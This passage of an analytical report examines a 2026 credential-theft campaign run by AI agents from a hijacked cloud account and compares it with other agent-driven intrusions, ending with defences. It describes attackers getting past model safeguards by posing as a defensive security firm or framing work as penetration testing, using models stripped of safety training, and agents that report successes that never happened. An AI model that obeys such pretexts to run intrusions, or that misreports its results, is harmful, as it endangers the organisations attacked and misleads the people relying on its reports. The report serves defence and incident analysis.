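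### Reconstructing an agent's work

The coverage doesn't describe how Mandiant reconstructed the campaign, but investigators of cloud break-ins generally combine several kinds of record. The cloud provider's log is especially useful because the provider stores it outside the machines the intruder controls. It typically shows which credential the intruder used, from what address, and when each machine started. Network records, if the customer has switched them on, show which systems those machines contacted and how much data came back. The machines' disks may contain the scanner, its results and the playbooks.

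A break-in that involves an agent can leave another kind of evidence, because coding assistants commonly save each session so that the user can resume it later. The saved session includes the user's prompts, the model's replies and the commands it ran. Unlike a list of commands alone, it can show what an intruder wanted and why the agent changed course, as well as what the intruder did. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed the Cisco Talos logs, which came from assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

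In an invented case, a saved session shows that the user asked for a scanner at 10:02 and the agent finished the first version at 10:09. The provider's log shows a new machine starting at 10:11. According to the network records, that machine contacted 300 systems by 10:20, then no others until 10:26. The session shows that the agent was rewriting the scanner during that gap because it had crashed on an unexpected reply. An investigator with only the network records might have thought the attacker had taken a break.

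Investigators still have to check the session against the other records, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened. If the agent reported 5,000 stolen keys and the results file contains 3,000, the file is better evidence.

Agents can also expose their own tools. ShieldCortex, a security vendor, describes an attacking agent that started a file server in its account's home folder. The server let researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, see all of the agent's tools.

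DUSTMAKER, the credential-stealing program that TeamPCP has used since April, puts files in coding assistants' hidden folders, where, according to SiliconANGLE, they look like ordinary developer clutter. An investigator who skips those folders could also miss an attacker's playbooks.

All this evidence can disappear. When a customer deletes a cloud machine, its disk is often deleted too. Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to work out when they stole data. It also considers the standard 90 days of log retention too short. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them lasting access, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, so the record of how they got in had usually expired. Ninety days of logs would easily cover a six-hour campaign, but might not cover the break-in before it if the attacker had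 held the account for months.

Google's description suggests that Mandiant recovered a good deal of evidence. Someone probably saw the prompt and the markdown files, since Google could say what the attacker used them for. The six-hour figure includes planning, which leaves little trace in network traffic, so it probably comes from a saved session or the dates on the files.

### Six hours and 14 days

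Mandiant uses "dwell time" for the period between a break-in and its discovery. The median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days.

The 14-day dwell time can't be compared directly with the campaign's six hours. Dwell time runs from the break-in until somebody discovers it, while the six hours are the time the attacker needed to do the work, probably counted from some point after the break-in. The host victim's dwell time is unknown. It could be well over 14 days if the attacker held the account for weeks beforehand, or less than a day if an alarm went off during the scan. Each third-party victim has a separate dwell time, which hasn't ended for those who still don't know about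 the theft.

Mandiant's median also covers its investigations of what it calls targeted attack activity. Small organisations that lose a few keys to a mass scan seldom hire such a firm, so the median may be a poor guide to how quickly they notice the theft.

The comparison still shows how little a faster discovery would save. Suppose a company cuts its detection time from 14 days to two. That saves 12 days' worth of documents if a spy is copying a few every day, but nothing if agents take everything in the first six hours. The owners of stolen credentials do get 12 more days to replace them, provided somebody tells them, and that may help a lot if the thief hasn't sold the credentials yet.

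Defenders also have less time for reasons other than AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which it attributes to closer cooperation between the groups. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

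*AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a separate intrusion in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in less than a day. Unit 42, which investigated it, warns that agents reduce the time between the steps of an attack. Security teams often recognise an intrusion by connecting several minor alarms, and they have less time to do so when the alarms come minutes apart.

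### Traces that agents leave

Agents can also be conspicuous. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 study published on 24 November 2026, examines attackers who used agents in real intrusions. The study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September, against targets in sectors including government, logistics, manufacturing and education, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). In each campaign, the attacker first planted a web shell, a small program on a website's server that lets an outsider run commands there. The attacker then gave an agent an objective and let it carry out most of the intrusion.

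The first sign was speed. The median gap between commands was 1.4 seconds when an agent was in control and 23.9 seconds when a person was. In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. The two agent figures may come from different campaigns, and the count of 800 excludes repeated commands, but together they suggest that agents work in quick bursts separated by longer pauses. An alarm based only on the hourly average could miss the bursts.

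The agents also wrote unusually tidy code. In every campaign, they grouped their commands under section headers, with titles between rows of equals signs, and added far more explanation than a person would. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes on what the agent was doing and why, which intruders normally have no reason to leave on a victim's server.

They also made little effort to be quiet. In one campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server and started planting web shells within two minutes. Over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 places, using five versions. Using several versions makes it harder to remove them all, but planting so many files so quickly also gives a defender more chances to notice one. In another campaign, an agent tried five ways to gain more control over a machine, one after another,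 and each failed attempt may have left a record.

These signs are useful but not very reliable on their own. Ordinary scripts, including administrators' maintenance scripts, also run commands quickly. Speed is better evidence of an agent when the commands also change in response to errors, as they did here. The headers and comments show at most that a model wrote the code, and many companies now run coding assistants on their servers. Faisal gives no figure for how often these signs would cause false alarms.

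An attacker could also easily remove some of these signs, for example by adding one line to a playbook instructing the agent to leave out comments and headers. Slowing the agent down would hide its speed but make the operation take much longer. If an agent that runs 800 commands waited 24 seconds after each, the waiting alone would take more than five hours, most of the time that the whole credential theft took.

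Faisal doesn't explain how Unit 42 chose its cases. If the researchers recognised agents partly by their headers, you would expect every campaign to have them, and the study would have missed agents that wrote plainer code.

The study is also less helpful for tracing an attack to a group. Investigators often link intrusions by their shared code, but an agent can write new code for every job. According to Faisal, this leaves no stable fingerprint to connect one attack with another.

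It is unclear whether the agents in the six-hour campaign left similar traces. If they did, the headers and notes would have been on the machines where the agents worked, inside the host victim's account. The third-party victims would have seen only requests from the scanner, an ordinary program that could look much the same whether an agent or a person had written it.

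## How autonomous was the system?

A person broke into the cloud account and gave the agents a goal. The agents then ran the scan and collected the credentials largely by themselves, so "autonomous" is a fair description of those steps, though misleading for the crime as a whole. Google also named a kind of autonomous attack it had not yet seen, but reporters disagree about what it was.

### Who decided what

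The table lists the main decisions in rough order.

| Decision | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To steal credentials in bulk | The attacker | Inference: the agents worked from the attacker's prompt and playbooks |
| How to break into the cloud account | The attacker | Google: the break-in came before the agents |
| What to put in the playbooks | Not disclosed | The author could be the attacker, another criminal or a model |
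| How to plan and build the campaign | The attacker and the system | Google: the attacker used the chatbot for both; the split is unknown |
| Which systems to target | Not disclosed | The list could have come from the attacker or the agents |
| How to run the scan | The system | Google |
| How to repair errors | The system | Google |
| When to change IP address | The system | Google, though a fixed rule in a script could have done it |
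| What to do with the stolen credentials | Not disclosed | No sale, extortion demand or fraudulent bill has come to light |

The attacker may have spent very little time on the operation, since a simple prompt takes a minute or two to type, but still chose the crime and whose account to run it from. The attacker may also have used AI for the break-in. ITPro's opening line, citing Google, says the agents broke in, but the same article later says the attacker broke in first in order to deploy them.

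Google attributed three jobs to the system: scanning, changing addresses and repairing errors. Only error repair clearly needs an agent, since ordinary scripts can do the other two. GTIG described systems "making dynamic decisions without the need for human oversight", but that passage, quoted by Gizmodo, was about attackers in general. The main evidence that this system made such decisions is its repairs, and it is unclear how many it made or how hard they were.

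If the model did most of the planning and building, that would be more impressive than any repair. But "the attacker used a chatbot to plan the campaign" doesn't show how much of the planning the model did, since the attacker could have accepted its first plan unread or rewritten it three times.

It is also uncertain how much the attacker intervened during the run. ITPro reports that the agents managed the scan, fixed errors and rotated addresses "without manual intervention". CyberInsider says they did so without "continuous" human input, and Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, says without "constant" input. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes of "little manual input".

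These are different claims. If the attacker had checked in every half hour and typed one correction each time, that would be about a dozen interventions over six hours, which would contradict ITPro's wording but not CyberInsider's or Morris's. ITPro's wording covers only those three jobs, so the attacker could still have stepped in elsewhere, for example to drop a group of targets that was producing nothing.

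The system was autonomous in roughly the sense that a driverless delivery van is. The van picks its lane and brakes for cyclists without help, but somebody else decides what it delivers and where. The comparison may overstate the system's autonomy, because nobody outside the investigation knows how often the attacker intervened.

### The September caveat

According to SiliconANGLE, Google's September report included the caveat that GTIG had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used "in the wild", meaning against real victims and not just in tests. eSecurity Planet similarly reports that Google had not seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

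CyberInsider reports a narrower version of the caveat, that GTIG had not seen pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days by themselves against real targets. Morris also limits the caveat to zero-days, as does Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*.

All five accounts paraphrase Google, so we can't tell its exact wording from them. The "zero-day" version is probably closer, because three accounts include the term, and a reporter shortening a technical sentence may well drop it but is unlikely to add it. Google may also have made both statements in different parts of a long report.

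The zero-day version of Google's statement is easy to reconcile with the six-hour campaign. The system Google said it had not seen would have to find a zero-day, work out how to exploit it and then attack somebody with it. The agents in this case scanned for weaknesses, probably known flaws and setup mistakes. Even if they did all of that unattended, they would fall well short of such a system.

SiliconANGLE's report that Google had seen no fully autonomous pipelines is harder to reconcile with this attack if read broadly. The agents ran a pipeline against real victims, from the first scan to the stolen credentials, apparently with little or no help. The same article calls the framework autonomous a few paragraphs earlier.

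One way to resolve this is to read "fully" strictly. A person broke into the cloud account, so the operation as a whole was not fully autonomous. That seems fair, because breaking in is a substantial part of an attack and a machine could in principle do it. It would be less fair to exclude the campaign because a person chose the goal. An attack would then be fully autonomous only if the AI system itself had decided to commit a crime, and the term would be useless for describing what criminals do with their tools.

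Mitchell's article on the move to agentic AI also says the research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks. Both versions of the caveat are consistent with that.

### The framework that a China-linked group tried to build

The China-linked espionage group that Google caught using Gemini planned a more ambitious system, an automated penetration-testing framework. Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a request for such a tool can look legitimate.

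According to Mitchell's article on live operations, the group wanted the framework to observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks. These included port scanning, which finds where a computer accepts network connections, and service parsing, which identifies the programs that respond there.

Google said the group got no further than trying to build it. This is poor evidence that such systems are still too difficult to build, even for spies, because Google disabled the assets tied to the project, and the coverage doesn't make clear whether the design had already failed by then. Google can also see what people do with Gemini much better than what they do with an open-weight model on their own machines, so a group that finished the same project privately might never appear in one of its reports.

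The tasks were also modest, since port scanning and service parsing come early in an intrusion and ordinary tools have long handled both. Letting the model decide what to do with the results would have been the new part. In the criminal's system, the playbooks may have specified many of those decisions in advance, which could be one reason it worked.

Mitchell describes a second China-linked group that was experimenting with an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and doing the work that follows. The group asked several models to write exploit scripts, compose targeted phishing messages and debug errors, which is closer to a programmer consulting chatbots than to an agent running an attack.

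### The November issue

Ten weeks later, GTIG subtitled its next issue "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes the main finding, that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers prepare and store what they need for an operation. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), the system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch. A patch changes the code where the flaw was, so the comparison shows an attacker where to look. The system then drafts an exploit and runs it automatically,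 to catch websites whose owners haven't installed the patch yet.

Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the framework exploited flaws that had already been patched. Security specialists call publicly known flaws like these n-days, where n is the number of days since the flaw became public.

Riley repeats the broad version of Google's September caveat, that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use, and writes that this has now changed. But the caveat may have been only about zero-days, in which case exploit_agent doesn't contradict it, because every flaw it works on already has a fix.

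That may be little comfort to defenders, because an attacker who can reach enough unpatched websites doesn't need a zero-day. Riley reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to study. Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, but the count doesn't show whether people or agents found them.

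The words "for the first time" also suggest that Google did not regard the six-hour campaign as fully automated discovery and exploitation. The campaign took place in the second quarter, before the period that the November issue covers, so exploit_agent would not have been the first if the campaign had qualified. The most likely reason is that the criminal's agents looked for weaknesses that somebody had already described, while exploit_agent worked out the flaw from the patch and wrote its own attack.

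People were also involved with exploit_agent. Its configuration file contains a comment in Russian instructing whoever sets it up to enter the API keys "right here, not in the chat". The victims' data suggests a particular focus on French media, entertainment and education websites, which a person presumably chose. Otto writes in his opening sentence that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", which is a stronger claim than the one in the Google sentence he quotes.

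It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data from victims, but it also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and planting web shells, so some of the data may have come from using those. Many of the agent's exploits may also have failed. Otto's article reports that after the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most didn't work. A system that runs its draft exploits automatically can tolerate many failures, but the number of drafts is a poor measure of the number of break-ins.

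The issue's other examples involve less autonomy. One intruder used CAIRN, a freely available multi-agent framework, against an organisation in the US aerospace sector. Another scanned organisations across Asia between late August and early October with a customised platform built on a similar tool, PentAGI. Riley says such frameworks automate separate steps of an intrusion. These cases show that attackers are adopting agents, but the claim that a threshold was crossed depends mainly on exploit_agent.

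### How far to trust Google's account

The best reason to trust Google's account of the six-hour campaign is that Mandiant investigated it first-hand. Google also reported limits that a company trying to frighten its customers could have omitted. It called the shift incremental, said what it had not seen, and included an unsuccessful spying project. In November, it added that agent frameworks leave noisy traces, which make them easier to detect for now.

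Google's account is very short, and outsiders don't have the logs, prompt or playbooks to check it against. Google also sells security products, so it had a reason to emphasize the system's autonomy. In November it advertised one of those products in a post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a headline without the September report's caution. But it also sells Gemini, so if the attacker's chatbot was Gemini, the company had a reason to say little about what the chatbot did.

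Google's own language also varies. Mitchell's article on live operations quotes GTIG calling one operation "a critical evolution in threat actor methodology", but doesn't make clear which operation GTIG meant. A critical evolution doesn't quite contradict an incremental shift, but the two phrases give very different impressions.

Some headlines claim more than Google did. The subheading of IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) says the attackers let AI agents "run the break-in", but the attacker had broken into the host victim's account before deploying any agents. The subheading is defensible only if "break-in" means the agents' later attacks on the third parties. The article is about the spring campaign, but it appeared on 17 November, the day after Google announced exploit_agent. A reader could easily confuse the two cases and conclude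 that Google had confirmed a credential theft with no human in the loop. The article's photo caption is more accurate because it describes a human operator aiming the AI.

These doubts affect some parts of the account more than others. Investigators can use files and logs to establish that a theft took place, that it came after the break-in and that agents did much of the work, and Mandiant is good at this kind of analysis. Proving that nobody intervened manually is harder, because a saved session records what the attacker typed into it but not what they typed into another chatbot or which files they edited by hand while the agents were running.

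If Mandiant recovered the messages the attacker sent during the six hours, Google could publish how many there were. That would make its claim much easier to judge and would not help other criminals.

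## How does it compare with other attacks run by AI agents?

Other attackers have used AI agents to carry out much of their attacks, both before and after the six-hour campaign. Five cases are public in enough detail to compare. In two of them, researchers could read the attacker's files, which outsiders can't do for the six-hour campaign.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing.

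Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from examining a target to breaking in. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

The group had connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools, so that the model could run them itself and act on the results. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of how hackers misuse its models, gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. The group used only 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers in the study. The study attributes the high score to the way the group chained those techniques together.

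Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's account. The company had released no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other traces that others could use to look for the same attacker, and critics doubted that spies were getting so much more out of Claude than ordinary users did. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because choosing a target matters more than scanning it but may take only one line in a log, while scanning may take several thousand.

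The spies' agents needed a person's approval for the most consequential steps. None of the coverage mentions such approvals in the six-hour campaign.

### The Bissa scanner

The six-hour campaign most resembles an operation run from a server that The DFIR Report analysed in April 2026. The server's owner called the main program Bissa scanner. Nothing connects the owner to the attacker in Google's case, but both collected credentials in bulk from strangers' systems, and the server shows in detail how such an operation can work.

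The server held more than 13,000 files in over 150 folders, including scanning programs, victims' data and records of the owner's sessions with AI tools. One person apparently ran the whole operation, because the scanner sent its alerts to a private Telegram chat with only one human member.

The scanner began with a list of targets and reserved some for each job. Systems like this reserve targets so that two copies of a program don't scan the same address. The scanner then tried the React2Shell flaw on each target. When that worked, it looked for cloud credentials, database logins, cryptocurrency wallets and .env files, which are text files where many web applications keep settings and passwords.

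For each successful break-in, the scanner sent the owner a one-line Telegram message. It identified the victim and summarised how much control the scanner had gained, which cloud service the victim used and which secrets looked recoverable. The owner could review hundreds of break-ins without opening any stolen files. Another program packed the .env files into archives and uploaded them to online storage.

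Once the scanner was working, none of this needed a language model. The owner used Claude Code mainly on the scanner's code. It traced missed targets, explained how the reservations worked, and documented the project well enough to rebuild parts of it. OpenClaw, the other AI tool, could control a browser on the server and was linked to a second Telegram bot. The AI tools therefore served more to maintain the scanner than to run it. By Google's account, the agents in the six-hour campaign did more to run the attack itself.

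The owner's storage contained more than 30,000 distinct .env filenames from 10 to 21 April, or about 2,500 a day and 625 every six hours. If each stolen file held five working or expired credentials, the scanner collected about 3,100 credentials in the time the other attacker needed for the whole campaign. Five per file is a guess, and the dates may show when the owner uploaded the files rather than when the scanner stole them, but the two rates were probably similar.

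The files are also easy to overcount, because the program uploaded many of them more than once. The archives held more than 65,000 entries, over twice the number of distinct filenames.

The number of victims is less clear. The DFIR Report counts more than 900 confirmed compromises and in one place calls them 900 companies, but a company can own several servers. There were over 30 .env filenames for every confirmed compromise, perhaps because one server can run many applications, each with its own file, or because the list of confirmed compromises is incomplete.

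Keys to AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials. The rest included keys to cloud accounts, databases, payment processors, banking connections and messaging services.

The owner then concentrated on victims that looked valuable, particularly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. One was a mid-sized tax and financial advisory firm. The server held clear evidence that the scanner had broken into the firm, along with bank account data, tax records, social security numbers and dates of birth. It also held payroll, supplier and invoice data from two other companies, but The DFIR Report couldn't establish how the owner had got into them, so they may not have been victims of the scanner.

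The scanner was still unfinished in April, seven months after the owner set up the online storage. A module for attacking WordPress sites could check whether a site had a vulnerable version of a plug-in, but the copy on the server had no code to exploit the vulnerability.

The DFIR Report notified the major victims and brought in law enforcement, so some owners had a chance to replace their keys.

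### A cloud intrusion in 72 hours

In July 2026, the Israeli security firm Sygnia reported that a lone attacker had taken over much of one organisation's Amazon cloud environment in 72 hours. An operation of that size would normally take one person several weeks, according to *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT.

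The attacker got an access key through a weakness in an application on the public internet. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attacker then used AI for four tasks at once: searching for more credentials, creating ways to get back in, copying databases, and disrupting services to show the victim what else was possible. Doing these tasks in parallel probably explains much of the attack's speed, since a person working alone would have to do them one after another or keep switching between them.

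The disruption was part of an extortion attempt. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the extortion succeeded, while ThaiCERT mentions only an attempt.

Sygnia examined the victim's systems but appears to have inferred the use of AI. Elektrine's *AI-Supercharged 72-Hour Cloud Attack Investigation*, a summary of the findings, cites the attacker's scripts, neatly structured report files and a lot of parallel activity as clues. These are good reasons to suspect an agent, but they don't show how many decisions it made. The "several weeks" is an estimate of how long somebody else would have needed, so it is less reliable than the 72-hour figure.

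The attacker Sygnia described searched a hijacked cloud environment for things to steal. The agents in the campaign Google reported also used a hijacked cloud environment, but as a base for stealing from others.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

On 30 October, Google wrote that recent intrusions had drawn attention to attackers' use of agentic frameworks. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released the best-known framework, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, after the six-hour campaign had taken place.

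Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. The user enters a target and an objective, and doesn't have to do much after that. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. All the agents record what they find in a shared map of the target, so each worker can see what the others have found.

Some ARTEX users are criminals and others appear to be Chinese spies. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level or similar access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

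*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Chinese-speaking hackers used a different framework, Cairn, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The 200 organisations were targeted but not necessarily breached, so that figure isn't comparable with Bissa scanner's 900 confirmed compromises.

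The three-hour figure for the ARTEX intrusions and Google's six-hour figure measure different things. The ARTEX figure covers the time from when the attacker started, with a finished tool, to when they gained control of a system. Google's figure includes building the tool and stealing the credentials.

Amazon found some attacks whose purpose was closer to that of the attack Google reported. Sabin reports that hackers used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen access to run more attacks.

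The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. In a statement quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and announced a move to a closed version. By then other people were already sharing copies.

### BOSSAI

In November, the security company Acronis described BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents that one person in Taiwan used to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI* lists emergency services, banks, universities and military systems among the targets. The agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

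The twelve agents could not pass messages to one another, so the attacker copied one agent's output and pasted it into the next. This made the operation less automated than the number of agents might suggest.

The attacker also had trouble with the models. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese models refused too, sometimes lecturing the attacker on the law. The attacker switched to "abliterated" models, which run on the user's own machine and have had their safety training removed, but these were less capable and made many mistakes. A scanning tool also reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre.

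The FBI's experience with ARTEX was different. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' consoles that investigators examined, and they showed no observable safeguards when the user presented the work as penetration testing. According to Acronis, nobody knows how the models in its case would have responded to a forged letter of permission.

More autonomy didn't always help the attacker. The agents had been instructed not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their assignment. A person would probably have asked about it. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions and collected data from three universities.

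### The cases side by side

The table leaves out details that exist for only one case.

| Case | Speed | Scale | Human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour campaign, spring 2026 | Under six hours to plan, build and run | Thousands of credentials | Broke into the cloud account and wrote the prompt; little or no reported help during the run | Mandiant investigated first-hand, but Google's account is short and its files are private |
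| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | No comparable total | About 30 targets, few successes | Four to six critical decisions per attack | Anthropic had its own records but released no technical traces |
| Bissa scanner, April 2026 | At least seven months of work | 900+ confirmed compromises | Ran the operation and asked AI for repairs | Strong: the attacker's programs, data and AI sessions |
| Sygnia's case, July 2026 | 72 hours | One large cloud environment | One person using AI for four parallel tasks | First-hand for the intrusion; the use of AI is an inference |
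| ARTEX, from August 2026 | Under three hours to privileged access in some cases | More than 200 organisations targeted by one group | Sets the target and objective | Several companies and the FBI, with detail varying by case |
| BOSSAI, November 2026 | No total time disclosed | Hundreds of targets, about ten reached | Passed results between agents by hand | Strong: over 90,000 files from the attacker's server |

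The reported human role is smallest in the attacks with the least evidence. In the two cases with the most complete records, a person was actively involved throughout. This may be a coincidence, since the systems differed, but it is a reason to be cautious about claims that no one intervened in operations whose records are private.

### How typical are these cases?

Most attackers don't seem to use AI in this way. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, the user had asked Claude to help develop attack tools, most often malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

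That second figure is a useful but imperfect guide to how unusual the six-hour campaign was. Lateral movement requires the model to deal with a live network it hasn't seen before, so it suggests the model was acting as an agent, not just helping to write code. But a thief who scans thousands of separate servers may never need to move laterally, so the campaign could have been highly automated and still not have counted among the 54.

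Like most people in the study, about 80% of whom misused Claude Code, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot. Attacks on cloud infrastructure made up a smaller share of the study's data than of real attacks generally.

Guru and colleagues scored 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the study and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that users asked less often for help developing tools and more often for help working inside a victim's systems, such as finding accounts and copying data out automatically.

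The 6.5% figure covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose accounts had enough detail to classify, so it is not an estimate for all criminals. The study also ended in March 2026, just before the quarter in which the six-hour campaign took place and four months before ARTEX appeared.

### Why the public sees these cases

People learn about an attack like this only if something exposes it. Anthropic caught the espionage group because the group was using Anthropic's own model. Bissa scanner and BOSSAI were discovered because their owners left servers open, and Google found the Recon server the same way. The attacker in Sygnia's case disrupted the victim's services and demanded money, which made the intrusion obvious. Cisco Talos devoted an episode of its podcast, Beers with Talos, to the prompt logs and agent files that attackers accidentally leave behind.

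The result is a selection effect. Suppose there are 100 careful attackers and 100 careless ones, and one careful attacker and 20 careless ones each leave a server open. Researchers who find all 21 servers would conclude that about 95% of attackers are careless, when the true share is half.

The mistakes in the BOSSAI files may therefore be less common among attackers in general. A more skilled person could have connected the agents properly and protected the server, and Acronis might never have found it. AI companies also can't catch attackers who run open-weight models privately.

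The effect can also make agents look better than they are. A campaign that finds nothing usually leaves no victim to hire Mandiant or Sygnia, so investigators see few complete failures. BOSSAI's open server is valuable partly because it preserved the unsuccessful attempts, including a long list of targets where the agents made no progress.

Some victims notice attacks themselves. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs spotted unusual activity in government systems in July 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in the attack, which took about four days. Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous", which is more careful than the "Fully Autonomous" in SecureWorld's headline.

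Counts of attack tools have the same weakness as counts of attacks. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 in December, about 90% of them first seen after the developer withdrew the tool. The FBI expects that many more are behind firewalls. But the December figure counts internet addresses, so a user who changes address may be counted twice. Some users may also be legitimate testers.

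### What was unusual about the six-hour case

Most parts of the six-hour campaign resemble parts of other attacks. Bissa scanner probably collected credentials at a similar rate, and the Recon server held more than Google's "thousands" probably means. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an earlier intruder who also changed internet addresses while moving through 19 identities in a victim's cloud, and who gained administrator control in under ten minutes. The attacker also did not need new hacking methods to work quickly. Sygnia's case involved only known techniques, and Unit 42 found no novel zero-day in a fast intrusion run by agents.

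The attack was unusual because the planning, building and theft all happened in one stretch of less than six hours. The person behind Bissa scanner spent months on a comparable system. The ARTEX users were fast, but somebody else had written their tool. If somebody else also wrote the six-hour attacker's playbooks, the attack would differ much less from the ARTEX ones.

If Google's description is right, the agents were also unusually independent during the run. By contrast, BOSSAI's operator carried messages between agents, the spies approved important steps, and Bissa scanner's owner asked for repairs.

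The campaign also came before ARTEX was released in July, so the attacker could not have downloaded it, though older frameworks may have been available. Since July, criminals have been able to start with a ready-made team of agents and skip the building work that made the six hours so surprising.

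## What could have stopped it?

The attacker used old techniques, so ordinary defences could have stopped much of the campaign if they were already in place or worked automatically. The host victim could have blocked the scan by restricting its servers' outgoing traffic. The third-party victims could have fixed known flaws and kept secrets out of files that outsiders could reach. Nobody outside the investigation can say which single measure would have been enough, because the coverage doesn't include how the attacker got into the cloud account or which weaknesses the agents found.

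*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also recommends ordinary defences against agent-based attacks in general.

### The host victim

The host victim's first chance was to keep the attacker out of its account. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* found that identity compromise, in which intruders enter a cloud with a real user's or program's credentials, was behind 83% of compromises.

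If the attacker got in using an exposed key, short-lived credentials might have helped. A developer may leave a key in a public file for months, but if the key expires after an hour, a thief has only that hour to use it. The protection is weaker if the intruder controls a machine that can request new keys, because the intruder can request them too. For people's accounts, CISA recommends logins that resist phishing, such as physical security keys, which won't work on a fake login page.

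Narrow permissions limit the damage an intruder can do. If a stolen key belongs to a nightly backup program and can only copy files into storage, a thief can't use it to start a machine and run agents there. Companies often grant broader permissions to save trouble later, and agents find them quickly. The FBI reports that ARTEX can test what a stolen cloud credential allows, with each test taking less than a second. Some intruders then started new cloud machines with powerful roles (sets of permissions that a machine receives automatically) to gain more control.

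A limit on new machines would probably have made less difference, because a scan needs little computing power. Such a limit can stop an intruder who wants a lot of it, like the one in the April case that Lojo describes.

Limits on outgoing traffic would have been more effective. A server that handles a shop's orders may need to contact only a payment processor, an email service and a source of software updates. If the shop allows those connections and blocks everything else, agents on that server can't scan other people's systems. They also can't reach a commercial chatbot unless the shop allows that connection too.

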